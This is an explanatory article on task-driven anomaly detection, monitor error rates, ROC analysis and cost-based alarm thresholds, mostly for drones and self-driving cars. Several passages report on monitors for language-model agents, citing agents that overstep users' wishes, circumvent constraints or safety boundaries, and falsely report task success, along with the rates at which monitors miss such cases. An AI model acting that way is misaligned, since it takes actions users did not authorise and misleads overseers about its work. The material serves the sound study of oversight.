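# Task-driven anomaly detection and the error rates of monitors

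## What a monitor does and how its errors are counted

Task-driven anomaly detection is a way of supervising machines that act on learned predictions. A monitor checks the machine while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems to have gone wrong. Ordinary anomaly detection raises an alarm for anything unusual, but task-driven detection does so only if the unusual thing also makes the machine's decision worse. Engineers developed the idea mainly for robots and self-driving cars. AI companies now run monitors with a similar purpose on language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands.

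Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the difference with two turns. A self-driving car predicts that another car will keep its lane, and plans its own path accordingly. The other car turns instead. If it turns right, into the self-driving car's lane, the plan has become dangerous. If it turns left, away from that lane, the prediction was just as wrong, but the road ahead is now clearer than before. A detector that measures only how unexpected the movement was will flag both turns. A task-driven monitor flags the turn into the lane and stays silent about the other one. The silence is worth having, because every needless alarm may make the car brake or swerve for nothing. (The detector that Farid and colleagues built on this example works from the planner's own costs.)

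### From input to decision

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe a delivery drone whose software forms a chain. Its perception system turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, a prediction module estimates how other objects will move, a planner chooses a path, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. An error early in this chain matters only if it affects the decision at the end. Failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed probably has no effect, but the drone may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

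A monitor can sit at several points on the chain. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), a survey of robot vision, sorts monitors by whether they check the model's input, its inner activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) or its output. The left and right turns differ in the self-driving car's own plan, so checking the camera image, the activations or the prediction is not quite enough to tell them apart. The monitor also needs some information from further down the chain. It has to work without the right answers, since nobody labels the images while the robot drives.

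Responses to an alarm vary. Rahman and colleagues mention handing control to a less capable but safer system, handing it to a human operator, and switching to a fail-safe mode. These safer behaviours are called fallbacks, and they can be dangerous too. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone with limited sensing should not land on a busy road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that even stopping may be wrong when a robot is supporting a person or balancing. The survey therefore asks designers to set, for each condition they monitor, the response, its deadline and the person responsible. The alarm must also come while there is still time to intervene safely.

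A monitor can usually respond more gently when it watches a software agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, in which a second language model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes halting a language-model agent before its next step and rolling it back to the step where the error occurred, so that it need not restart the whole task. A false alarm then leads to only one retry, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop on a motorway.

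### Counting the errors

Every case a monitor handles has one of four outcomes. An alarm on a harmful case is a hit, and silence on a harmful case is a miss. An alarm on a harmless case is a false alarm, and silence on a harmless case is correct.

The driving study supplies real numbers. Farid and colleagues took 2,568 short stretches of driving and labelled each by hand, according to whether it contained a prediction error that mattered for the car's task. Only 3.5% did. They then reported their detector's two error rates at its best setting. Multiplying out those percentages and rounding gives roughly these counts:

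| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 hits | 7 misses | 90 |
| Harmless | 208 false alarms | 2,270 correct silences | 2,478 |
| Total | 291 | 2,277 | 2,568 |

Four quantities come out of the table:

- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm: 208 / 2,478, or 8.4%.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that pass without one: 7 / 90, or about 8%. The remaining 92% is the detection rate, also called recall.
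- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are harmful: 90 / 2,568, or 3.5%.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that fall on harmful cases: 83 / 291, or 28.5%.

People often confuse the first of these with the last. A false positive rate of 8.4% sounds as if about one alarm in twelve were false, when in fact more than seven in ten are. The harmless cases outnumber the harmful ones by about 27 to 1, so even a small fraction of them swamps the hits. Writing π for prevalence, the relation is

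$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

If the same detector, with the same two error rates, were used on roads where one stretch in a thousand was harmful, its precision would fall to about 1%. On a test set that was half harmful, its precision would be 92%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence.

Prevalence is also the baseline for precision, because alarms raised at random have a precision equal to it. One of the detectors that Farid and colleagues used for comparison raises an alarm whenever the other car's movement is improbable under the prediction, whether or not it matters to the plan. This is the detector that flags both turns. At its best setting, it had a false positive rate of 45.9% and a false negative rate of 24.5%, or about 68 correct alarms among 1,200. Its precision was therefore under 6%, compared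 with 3.5% for random alarms.

Some monitors do worse than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports on a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when it finds signs of error. In one set of runs, 56% of the answers were wrong, so withholding answers at random would have had a precision of about 56%. One layer of the monitor withheld 139 answers with a precision of 85%. Another withheld 62 with a precision of 24%, partly because its search for numbers also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

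A monitor with low precision can still be useful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on a task they have not completed. When its detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these false successes, and half of its alarms were false. A person who reads only the flagged runs still finds a false success about seven times as often as someone who reads runs at random. With the same number of flags, the study's best language-model judge caught 13% of the false successes, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

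The false negative rate is harder to measure than the false positive rate because it is calculated from harmful cases, which are rare. Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions but could collect only 52 real ones in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The monitor missed 17% of these, or about nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the true rate. A single miss rate also averages over different kinds of harm. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a language model acting as judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of the cases in which the agent's context had become corrupted. The study's own monitor caught all the corrupted contexts.

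### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most monitors compute a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also causes more false alarms. If the threshold is low enough, the monitor misses nothing because it raises an alarm on every case, so a miss rate is close to meaningless without the false positive rate. The two rates at the chosen threshold are the monitor's operating point.

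Anthropic's monitor has a similar trade-off between its two stages. The first is a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt. Alone, it wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overstepping ones. A slower second stage then reasons about the actions the filter flagged and allows many of them, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to the 17% given above. Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a threshold should be chosen on the same basis.

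The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every available trade-off between detections and false alarms. It plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it always does. Random scores give a straight diagonal between the two corners. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply towards the top left, where it would detect every anomaly with no false alarms.

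The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On the driving data, the cost-based detector reached 0.946, and the detector that flags any improbable movement reached 0.693.

AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't give users the threshold they need. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested its monitors on agent runs that another project had collected. One monitor ranked the runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.779, but its alarms caught only 31% of the unsafe runs because its threshold did not carry over to the new agents. Someone who chooses a monitor for its AUROC still has to find a threshold that works where the monitor will run.

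The ROC curve also omits prevalence. Its false positive rate comes from the harmless cases alone and its detection rate from the harmful ones alone, so the curve looks the same whether one case in two is harmful or one in a thousand. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that this makes ROC plots deceptive when one class is much larger than the other, and they recommend plotting precision against recall. The driving detector, for example, looks excellent on the ROC plot because its operating point is close to the top left corner, but most of its alarms are false.

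### One input, one run, or a lasting change

Much of the older work on monitors aims to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The term usually means that the data come from a different probability distribution than the training data, as when engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and then fly it at night. Sinha and colleagues note that there is no generally agreed precise definition. The term is hard to apply to a single image, which does not have a distribution, so in practice a detector measures how far the image lies from the training images, or how probable it is under a model of them.

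An OOD input can be harmless, like the distant bird. A model can also fail on an input from its own training distribution if that kind of input was rare in the training set. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore raise false alarms and miss harmful inputs if it were judged by what happens to the drone.

An alarm may concern one input, such as a single camera image or command, and then the response must usually be immediate. It may also concern a whole run, such as one flight or one task from start to finish. A drone can tolerate an occasional missed detection but perhaps not ten in a row, and an agent's false report of success becomes apparent only when the work is over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the growing sequence of actions of an agent working autonomously for long periods. The monitor checks for signs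 that the agent is circumventing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may decide that the alarm was false and let the work continue.

Error rates per input and per run are not comparable. Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate is per action. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 harmless actions under review would have a 55% chance of at least one. That is tolerable when a false alarm only causes a retry, but it would be a serious nuisance if each one ended the session.

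Finally, the alarm may concern a lasting change in conditions. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, consider a drone that steers by camera and flies equally well whatever the colours and lighting around it. Moving the drone to buildings with different colours changes the distribution of its environments but not its performance, so the monitor should not raise an alarm. It should raise one if the drone moves to buildings with more obstacles. They measure performance by a cost, which is higher the worse a flight goes, and count new conditions as OOD only if the drone's expected cost is higher there than under the training conditions. Bad flights also happen under familiar conditions, so the monitor needs results from several flights to detect such a change. The response is also slower. The operator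 might switch the drone to a very cautious way of flying, ground it, or retrain it on data from the new buildings.

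## Deciding which events the monitor should flag

An engineer has to decide what a monitor should catch before counting its misses. The engineer could want it to flag every input that looks unlike the training data, every mistake the model makes, or only the mistakes that have bad consequences. A monitor that does very well by one of these criteria can do badly by another.

In the earlier delivery drone example, the model *f* takes an input *x* (a camera image plus wind and battery readings) and outputs a description of the surroundings, *f*(*x*). The correct description is Ω(*x*). A planner then picks an action, such as flying on, going round an obstacle or landing.

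### Four possible targets

The most familiar target is the *unusual input*. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it through a domain, D_ID, that contains everything from the same distribution as the training data. The perfect monitor *m* outputs 1, an alarm, for anything outside the domain:

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

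*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the same idea as a statistical test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that *x* came from the training distribution and the alternative is that it came from a different one, so this definition, like the previous one, does not involve the model *f*. The detector computes a statistic from *x* and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is below a threshold.

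It does appear in the second target, the *wrong output*. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is right its scope:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

The monitor should flag every event outside the network's scope. If engineers retrain the network, its scope changes, and so do the events the monitor should flag.

For the *higher cost* target, let a(*y*) be the action with the lowest expected cost if the description *y* is true, and let C(a, *x*) be the expected cost of taking action a when the input is *x*. The planner trusts the model, so it takes a(*f*(*x*)). The monitor should raise an alarm when

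$$C\big(a(f(x)),\,x\big) > \bar{c} + \delta$$

where c̄ is the average cost under the training conditions and δ is a margin. Without the margin, a good share of ordinary flights would count as harmful merely for going slightly worse than average. Farid and colleagues use the same comparison for a whole distribution of environments.

The last target is the *changed decision*. Here the monitor should raise an alarm only if correcting the model's description would change the best action:

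$$a(f(x)) \neq a(\Omega(x))$$

Only a wrong output can lead to a different decision than the correct output would have, and many wrong outputs lead to the same one. When the decisions differ, the difference in loss between the two actions, which decision theorists call regret, measures how much the mistake matters.

The table applies the four definitions to six invented cases. The two bottom rows give the error rates of one monitor, which raises an alarm only for the roofs, the kite and the crane.

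| Case | Unusual input | Wrong output | Higher cost | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red roofs, absent from the training images. The model describes the scene correctly. | flag | – | – | – |
| A distant kite of an unfamiliar shape. The model labels it a bird. | flag | flag | – | – |
| A power line across the path, like many in the training images. The model misses it. | – | flag | flag | flag |
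| A new type of crane across the path. The model misses it. | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| A strong headwind of a familiar kind. The model is right, and the drone will be late whatever it does. | – | – | flag | – |
| Open sky. The model is right. | – | – | – | – |
| *False negative rate of the monitor* | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| *False positive rate of the monitor* | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

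The monitor detects unusual inputs perfectly. If it is meant to detect higher cost, it does worse than a coin toss, which would on average miss half the harmful cases and flag half the harmless ones.

The headwind case shows how the two targets that involve cost differ. The flight will go badly, but the drone has no better option, so an alarm is useful only if someone outside the drone can act on it, such as by warning the customer. Conversely, a drone on a short, easy trip might mistake a shadow for a wall and go round it. The trip's cost is still below average, so a monitor with the higher-cost target would not flag it, even though flying straight on would have had a lower cost.

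A task-driven monitor is meant to flag events that raise the task's cost or change the planner's decisions. Identifying these events requires knowing the planner and what the task is worth, whereas checking for wrong outputs requires only labelled images. That is probably why most of the evidence against detecting unusual inputs concerns wrong outputs.

### What a perfect detector of unusual inputs misses

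Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard collections of small images with nine sets of OOD images. Of the three collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show everyday objects and animals, and SVHN shows house numbers. Three of the OOD sets contained classes that the network had never learned, three contained familiar images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios.

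Their main experiment simulated a detector that never confused OOD images with familiar ones, which was possible because the researchers knew which images were OOD. They then counted how many of the network's errors this detector caught. Even in the most favourable condition, new classes, the median recall over 18 experiments was below 0.93, so in most cases the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected a substantial share of correct predictions. It rejected no correct predictions among the new classes, but only because a network cannot correctly classify an image when it has no label for the image's class.

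Guérin and colleagues conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. The 7% may even be too favorable, because OOD images made up a large part of each test. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses about 5% of the network's errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, it misses about 83% of them, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

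The researchers also compared six real monitors. Two of them look at the network's internal representation of an image: one measures its distance from the training images, and the other, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the representations of the training images and flags whatever falls outside. The other four use the scores that the network computes for each class, with or without first clipping its highest internal values. The researchers compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once on detecting OOD images and once on detecting errors. The two comparisons came out differently. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, for example, but did not catch the largest share of OOD images. An engineer who picks a monitor from an OOD leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one. (All the monitors that needed a threshold got the best one for the test data, which nobody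 would know in practice, so the study compares them at their best.)

A monitor that flags unusual inputs also needs someone to decide where "unusual" begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Any of these steps could mark the boundary. Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous definition: a set of images is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. But that definition depends on the network, and it applies only to sets of images, not to single images.

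Engineers usually build a monitor from all the training images, including those that the network still misclassifies after training (127 out of 50,000 in one case). Leaving these out raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision. The gain is small but takes no extra effort. Leaving them out makes sense only if the monitor is meant to flag wrong outputs, because the misclassified images are as much a part of the training distribution as any others.

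Later studies in other fields found similar results. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They then tested the networks on simulated images without the noise and on real radar images taken from similar angles. Their detector flags an image if its internal representation is further from that of the nearest training image than a threshold that 99% of the training images fall within. It flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks were more accurate on the simulated images. Depending on the network, it flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean images, of which the networks classified 91% to 99% correctly. It flagged 16% to 32% of the real images, of which the networks classified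 69% to 87% correctly.

The radar results partly support the detector. The networks were right on 52% to 78% of the real images that it flagged and on 76% to 92% of the rest, so its alarms were somewhat informative about the risk of error within that set, although the comparison between sets was misleading.

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tried eight ways of measuring a network's uncertainty on fetal ultrasound scans. Better detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) scans did not guarantee better decisions about when the network should abstain.

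### From the model to the whole system

Sinha and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the term OOD itself, which covers two ideas. One is *distributional shift*, a change in the distribution of the data. The inputs may change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, as on the drone's night flights. Some answers may become more or less common, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. The relation itself may also change, as when a drone's motors wear out and the same command produces a different movement.

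The other, *functional uncertainty*, is about which of a particular model's predictions can be trusted. It can be high for a rare input from the training distribution and low after a harmless shift away from that distribution.

The distinction matters for choosing a target because assessing a model's competence requires a measure of good performance. Sinha and colleagues mention two kinds. A generic measure compares the model's predicted probabilities with the true ones, which leads to something like the wrong-output target. A tailored measure, such as how well the drone lands, leads to cost as the target.

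They argue for the tailored kind in robotics. Knowing that the model is uncertain about an input is useful, but the engineer must then work out how that uncertainty affects the rest of the system, because the same mistake has different effects in different systems and even in the same system at different moments. A fast-moving robot that fails to detect an obstacle in a single image can be left unable to avoid it, whereas a hovering drone could usually wait for the next image.

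The rest of the system can also supply evidence that the model lacks. A drone may carry sensors that its vision network does not use. A household robot can compare its learned policy's proposed grasp with one from a classical method, and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

The argument is convincing, but Sinha and colleagues present a research agenda and give no formula for the "goal-oriented" measure of uncertainty they ask for. A system-level target also takes more work to maintain. If the company fits the drone with faster motors, the set of events the monitor should flag changes, even though the vision network is the same.

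### A score that follows the model's sensitivity

*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) takes a smaller step in the same direction. Its method scores an input by how unusual it is in the respects the model responds to. The method needs a trained model and an estimate of the shape of the training distribution, but no examples of failures.

The calculation for one image goes as follows:

1. Choose a single number from the model's output to study. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class that it predicts. Call it *f*(*x*).
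2. Compute the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), which says how that number would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Estimate ∇log *p*(*x*), the direction in which the image would have to change to become more typical of the training data. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can supply this estimate.
4. Combine the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

5. Subtract the average value of this quantity on held-out training images, and compare the result with a threshold.

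The term Δ*f*(*x*) is the sum of the second derivatives, which measures how the model's output curves. Including it makes the expression average exactly zero over the training distribution, a property known as Stein's identity. Step 5 is needed because the diffusion model is imperfect, so in practice the average is not quite zero.

The link to the task becomes visible when the data come from a new distribution *q*. Under some smoothness conditions, the average score is then

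$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}_p f(X)] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f(X)\cdot\nabla\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right]$$

The first gradient on the right-hand side describes what the model is sensitive to, and the second describes how the distribution has shifted. Their dot product is zero when they are at right angles, so even a large shift leaves the average score at zero if it does not affect the model's output.

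A two-dimensional example from the paper illustrates this. The training points come from a standard bell-shaped distribution around the origin, and the model has to predict x₂ − x₁. For a model that has learned this formula exactly, the score is x₁ − x₂. Moving all the points 10 units along the diagonal on which both coordinates increase together leaves the average score at 0, while moving them 10 units along the other diagonal changes it to about 14. A detector that measures only distance from the training data gives the same result for both moves. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this problem and found that its errors rose and fell with the score as they varied the direction of the shift.

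The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits. Moving a digit inside a larger frame changed neither the network's accuracy nor the score, while rotating it reduced the accuracy and raised the score. A likelihood-based detector could not distinguish the two changes.

The results on larger benchmarks are more mixed. Kozyra and Reinert compared ten methods on altered, attacked and foreign images set against CIFAR-10. TASTE had the highest average AUROC, but it was only 0.63, and the runner-up had 0.61. TASTE's false positive rate at a detection rate of 95% was 82%. On four of the ten adversarial attacks, its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the second derivatives required too much computation, so the researchers dropped them and combined the responses of the 100 classes with the most extreme values. This version had an average AUROC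 of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the best rival. On the foreign images alone, TASTE scored 0.85 and another detector scored 0.94.

These benchmarks are an odd test of a task-aware method. They score a detector on how well it separates altered images from unaltered ones, whether or not the classifier still gets the altered image right. A monitor that correctly did not flag harmless alterations would lose points. The experiments with shifted points and rotated digits fit the method's purpose better, but they are much simpler than anything a drone would encounter.

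The score also measures how sensitive a prediction is to the input, not whether the prediction is wrong. The model that has learned x₂ − x₁ exactly still gets the average score of 14 after the second move, although all its predictions are correct. A low score for a wrong prediction is more dangerous. If a drone's network has learned to ignore thin wires, its output hardly changes with the pixels that show a wire, so those pixels add almost nothing to the score. The method also ignores the consequences of a wrong prediction, because "task" here means only the model's prediction, not what the planner does with it.

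Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge several limits of their method. It depends on the quality of the diffusion model and on the number chosen in step 1, and they know of no simple way to check whether a diffusion model is accurate enough. The subtraction in step 5 does not remove errors that arise only under the new distribution. Their guarantees apply to averages and do not ensure a reliable score for any single image. TASTE is also slow, which could matter on a fast-moving robot. On ImageNet, it took about 120 milliseconds per image on a high-end processor, compared with 6 for the simplest method.

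Another way to account for the model is to score its prediction together with the input. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2026) does this for models that predict quantities in fields such as weather forecasting and fluid dynamics. It uses a diffusion model to estimate how likely the pair is, so a familiar input with an implausible prediction can also get a bad score.

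### The case for flagging anything unusual

Some engineers may still prefer an alarm for everything unusual. One good argument for this is that the task may change. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot trained on ten chores for the best average performance. It turns out to be poor at sweeping, and its users ask it to sweep more often than the engineers expected. A monitor whose costs and threshold reflect the old mix of chores may now be badly wrong, whereas a detector of unusual inputs doesn't depend on a list of chores.

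When a robot's task changes, engineers can rewrite the cost function and, if they have kept recordings, rescore old cases before the robot starts its new work. Many detectors of unusual inputs also depend on the task, because they use the internal representations of a network that learned one particular task. In the ultrasound study, the ability to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) scans varied significantly with the network's classification task, and the best task depended on the kind of shift.

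A more serious objection is that the cost may be wrong or impossible to observe. Suppose a drone company counts collisions and late parcels but leaves out the harm from low-flying drones frightening horses. The monitor will not flag a flight that frightens a horse, even if the rider is badly hurt. Some costs appear only weeks later. Sinha and colleagues accept that engineers generally cannot identify every feature of the environment that affects a robot's reliability.

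One reply is that someone also has to choose which inputs count as unusual, as the brightened photographs showed, and that a written cost can at least be inspected and corrected. The rider can complain that it leaves out horses. But this answers only part of the objection, because where nobody can write down a reasonable cost, an alarm for unusual inputs may be the only one available, and the operator has to put up with its false alarms.

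A harmless anomaly may also be the first sign of a harmful one. Motors that respond a little late today may fail next week, and an unfamiliar bird that is far away now may be close in ten seconds. A monitor that waits until an anomaly harms the task may leave no time to respond.

This objection applies mostly to costs that cover only the near future. If the cost covers the rest of the flight, or the rest of the motor's life, then a sign that reliably precedes harm already raises the expected cost, and the monitor should flag it. The difficulty is knowing which signs precede harm. Engineers can learn this from recordings only if the same trouble has happened before, so the objection still holds for new oddities. How much it matters depends on the response. Slowing down for an unexplained noise does little harm, but an emergency landing may be more dangerous than the noise.

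Finally, unusual data are valuable for retraining. Sinha and colleagues point out that saving data only after a failure is not enough, because a reliable system hardly ever fails, even when its components often make mistakes. This is a good reason to record unusual inputs, but the system can do so without raising an alarm. A drone can save an odd image for the engineers and fly on, as long as it has room to store it. The threshold for recording can be much lower than the threshold for an alarm, since a needless recording takes up only some storage and perhaps a few minutes of someone's time.

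Even when a monitor's purpose is to record unusual inputs, engineers should check that it finds them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises many popular detectors from the opposite side to Guérin and colleagues. These detectors look for unusual internal representations or unconfident predictions, neither of which an input from a different distribution need produce. If a network confidently classifies an unfamiliar animal as a cat, and represents it much as it represents cats, such a detector will not record the picture.

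## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Once engineers have decided which events are harmful, they need to choose how high the anomaly score must be before the monitor interrupts the machine. Suppose a crash costs the drone company 51 units of money, and an emergency landing costs 1 unit whether or not it was needed. If landing always prevents the crash, an alarm on a harmful case saves 50 units and an alarm on a harmless case wastes 1.

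### The expected-cost rule

Let B be the loss that an alarm averts on a harmful case, and C the cost of a false alarm. If the current input is harmful with probability p, an alarm is worth raising when its expected saving exceeds its expected waste:

$$pB > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The drone should land when the probability of failure exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This means landing even when the flight would very probably have been fine, so a monitor that raises many false alarms may be working correctly.

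The rule predates modern machine learning. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. He described the best rejection rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual version of Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs c and a right answer costs nothing, so the machine should reject whenever its probability of error exceeds c. This is the drone's rule with the crash as the unit of cost, where C = c, B = 1 − c and the threshold is c.

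*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier doesn't need the exact probability. If c is 0.2 and there are two classes, it should accept the more likely one when its probability is above 0.8, and whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't matter. This helps the drone company less, because its monitor has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. When the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule is no longer optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave a better trade-off on remote-sensing images.

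*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold from four costs, one for each combination of alarm or silence with harm or no harm. B and C are differences between these costs, and Elkan warns that people easily measure them from different baselines. Suppose the emergency landing costs 20 units instead of 1. An alarm before a crash then saves 31 units, because the company still pays for the landing, and the threshold is 20/51, or 39%. An engineer who counts the full 51 units as saved would set the threshold at 28%.

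The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. If the bank refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was not. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $20 payment only when it is above 34%. A drone over a crowded square should likewise have a lower threshold than the same drone over an empty field.

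### An accurate monitor that loses money

Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful, and the drone's monitor catches 95% of harmful inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 inputs, the monitor saves the company an average of 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 units. It also raises an average of 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false alarms, at 1 unit each. The company has a net loss of 2.45 units, so it would do better without the monitor.

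The average gain per input, with π for prevalence, is

$$\pi B\,(1-\text{FNR}) - (1-\pi)\,C\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Setting this to zero gives the false positive rate at which the monitor breaks even:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi B\,(1-\text{FNR})}{(1-\pi)\,C} = \frac{47.5}{999} \approx 4.75\%$$

Reducing false positives would help far more than catching more harmful inputs. Catching every harmful input at a false positive rate of 5% would gain only 0.05 units per 1,000 inputs. Lowering that rate to 1% while still catching 95% of harmful inputs would gain 37.5 units.

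Equivalently, a monitor is worth using if its precision is above C/(B + C). The drone's monitor has a precision of 1.87%, below the required 1.96%.

These figures hold only if the landing always works. If it prevents only half the crashes, B falls to 24.5 and the break-even false positive rate falls to 2.3%. B therefore depends on how well the fallback works as much as on the harm, which is why researchers also measure the break-even rate on robots that act on their alarms.

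Medical researchers make the same calculation and call it net benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains how to work out the relative harm of the two errors by asking people what threshold they would use. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, the drone's operators could say how many needless landings they would accept to prevent one crash.

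*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a classifier as useful only if it has a higher net benefit than both treating everybody and treating nobody. For the drone, landing at every input would lose 949 units per 1,000 inputs, so a useful monitor has to do better than never landing. If more than one input in 51 were harmful, landing at every input would be better than never landing.

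### Prevalence and the ROC curve

The drone's monitor may still be worth keeping with a different threshold. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line in the ROC plot, with slope

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,C}{\pi B}$$

The best threshold is where the highest such line touches the monitor's ROC curve. In the drone example the slope is 999/50, or about 20, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the detection rate by at least 20 points. The curve is that steep only near the bottom left corner.

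The table shows how far the best threshold moves, assuming that the scores of harmless and harmful inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives exactly the 5% and 95% rates above. B stays at 50 and C at 1, and gains are per 1,000 inputs.

| Harmful inputs | Slope | Best false positive rate | Detection rate there | Gain at best threshold | Gain at 5% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
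| 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 13.1% | 98.5% | 4,807 | 4,705 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.98 | 3.2% | 92.5% | 431 | 426 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 76.9% | 33 | −2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.06% | 51.4% | 2 | −45 |

If one input in 1,000 is harmful, raising the threshold turns the loss of 2 units into a gain of 33, although the monitor then misses 23% of the harmful inputs. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the best threshold misses almost half of them. An operator may find that hard to accept, but at these costs a more sensitive monitor would lose more through unnecessary landings than it saved by preventing crashes.

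The threshold on p remains 1/51 in every row, but the score that corresponds to a 2% risk changes. This matters when engineers train a monitor on a set that is half harmful, as they often do because harmful cases are scarce. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the monitor's probabilities to a new prevalence, provided that harmful cases look the same in use as in training, and harmless cases do too. If one input in 1,000 is harmful in use, a monitor trained on the balanced set has to report a probability of about 95% before the true risk reaches 1/51, so without the correction the drone would land far too often.

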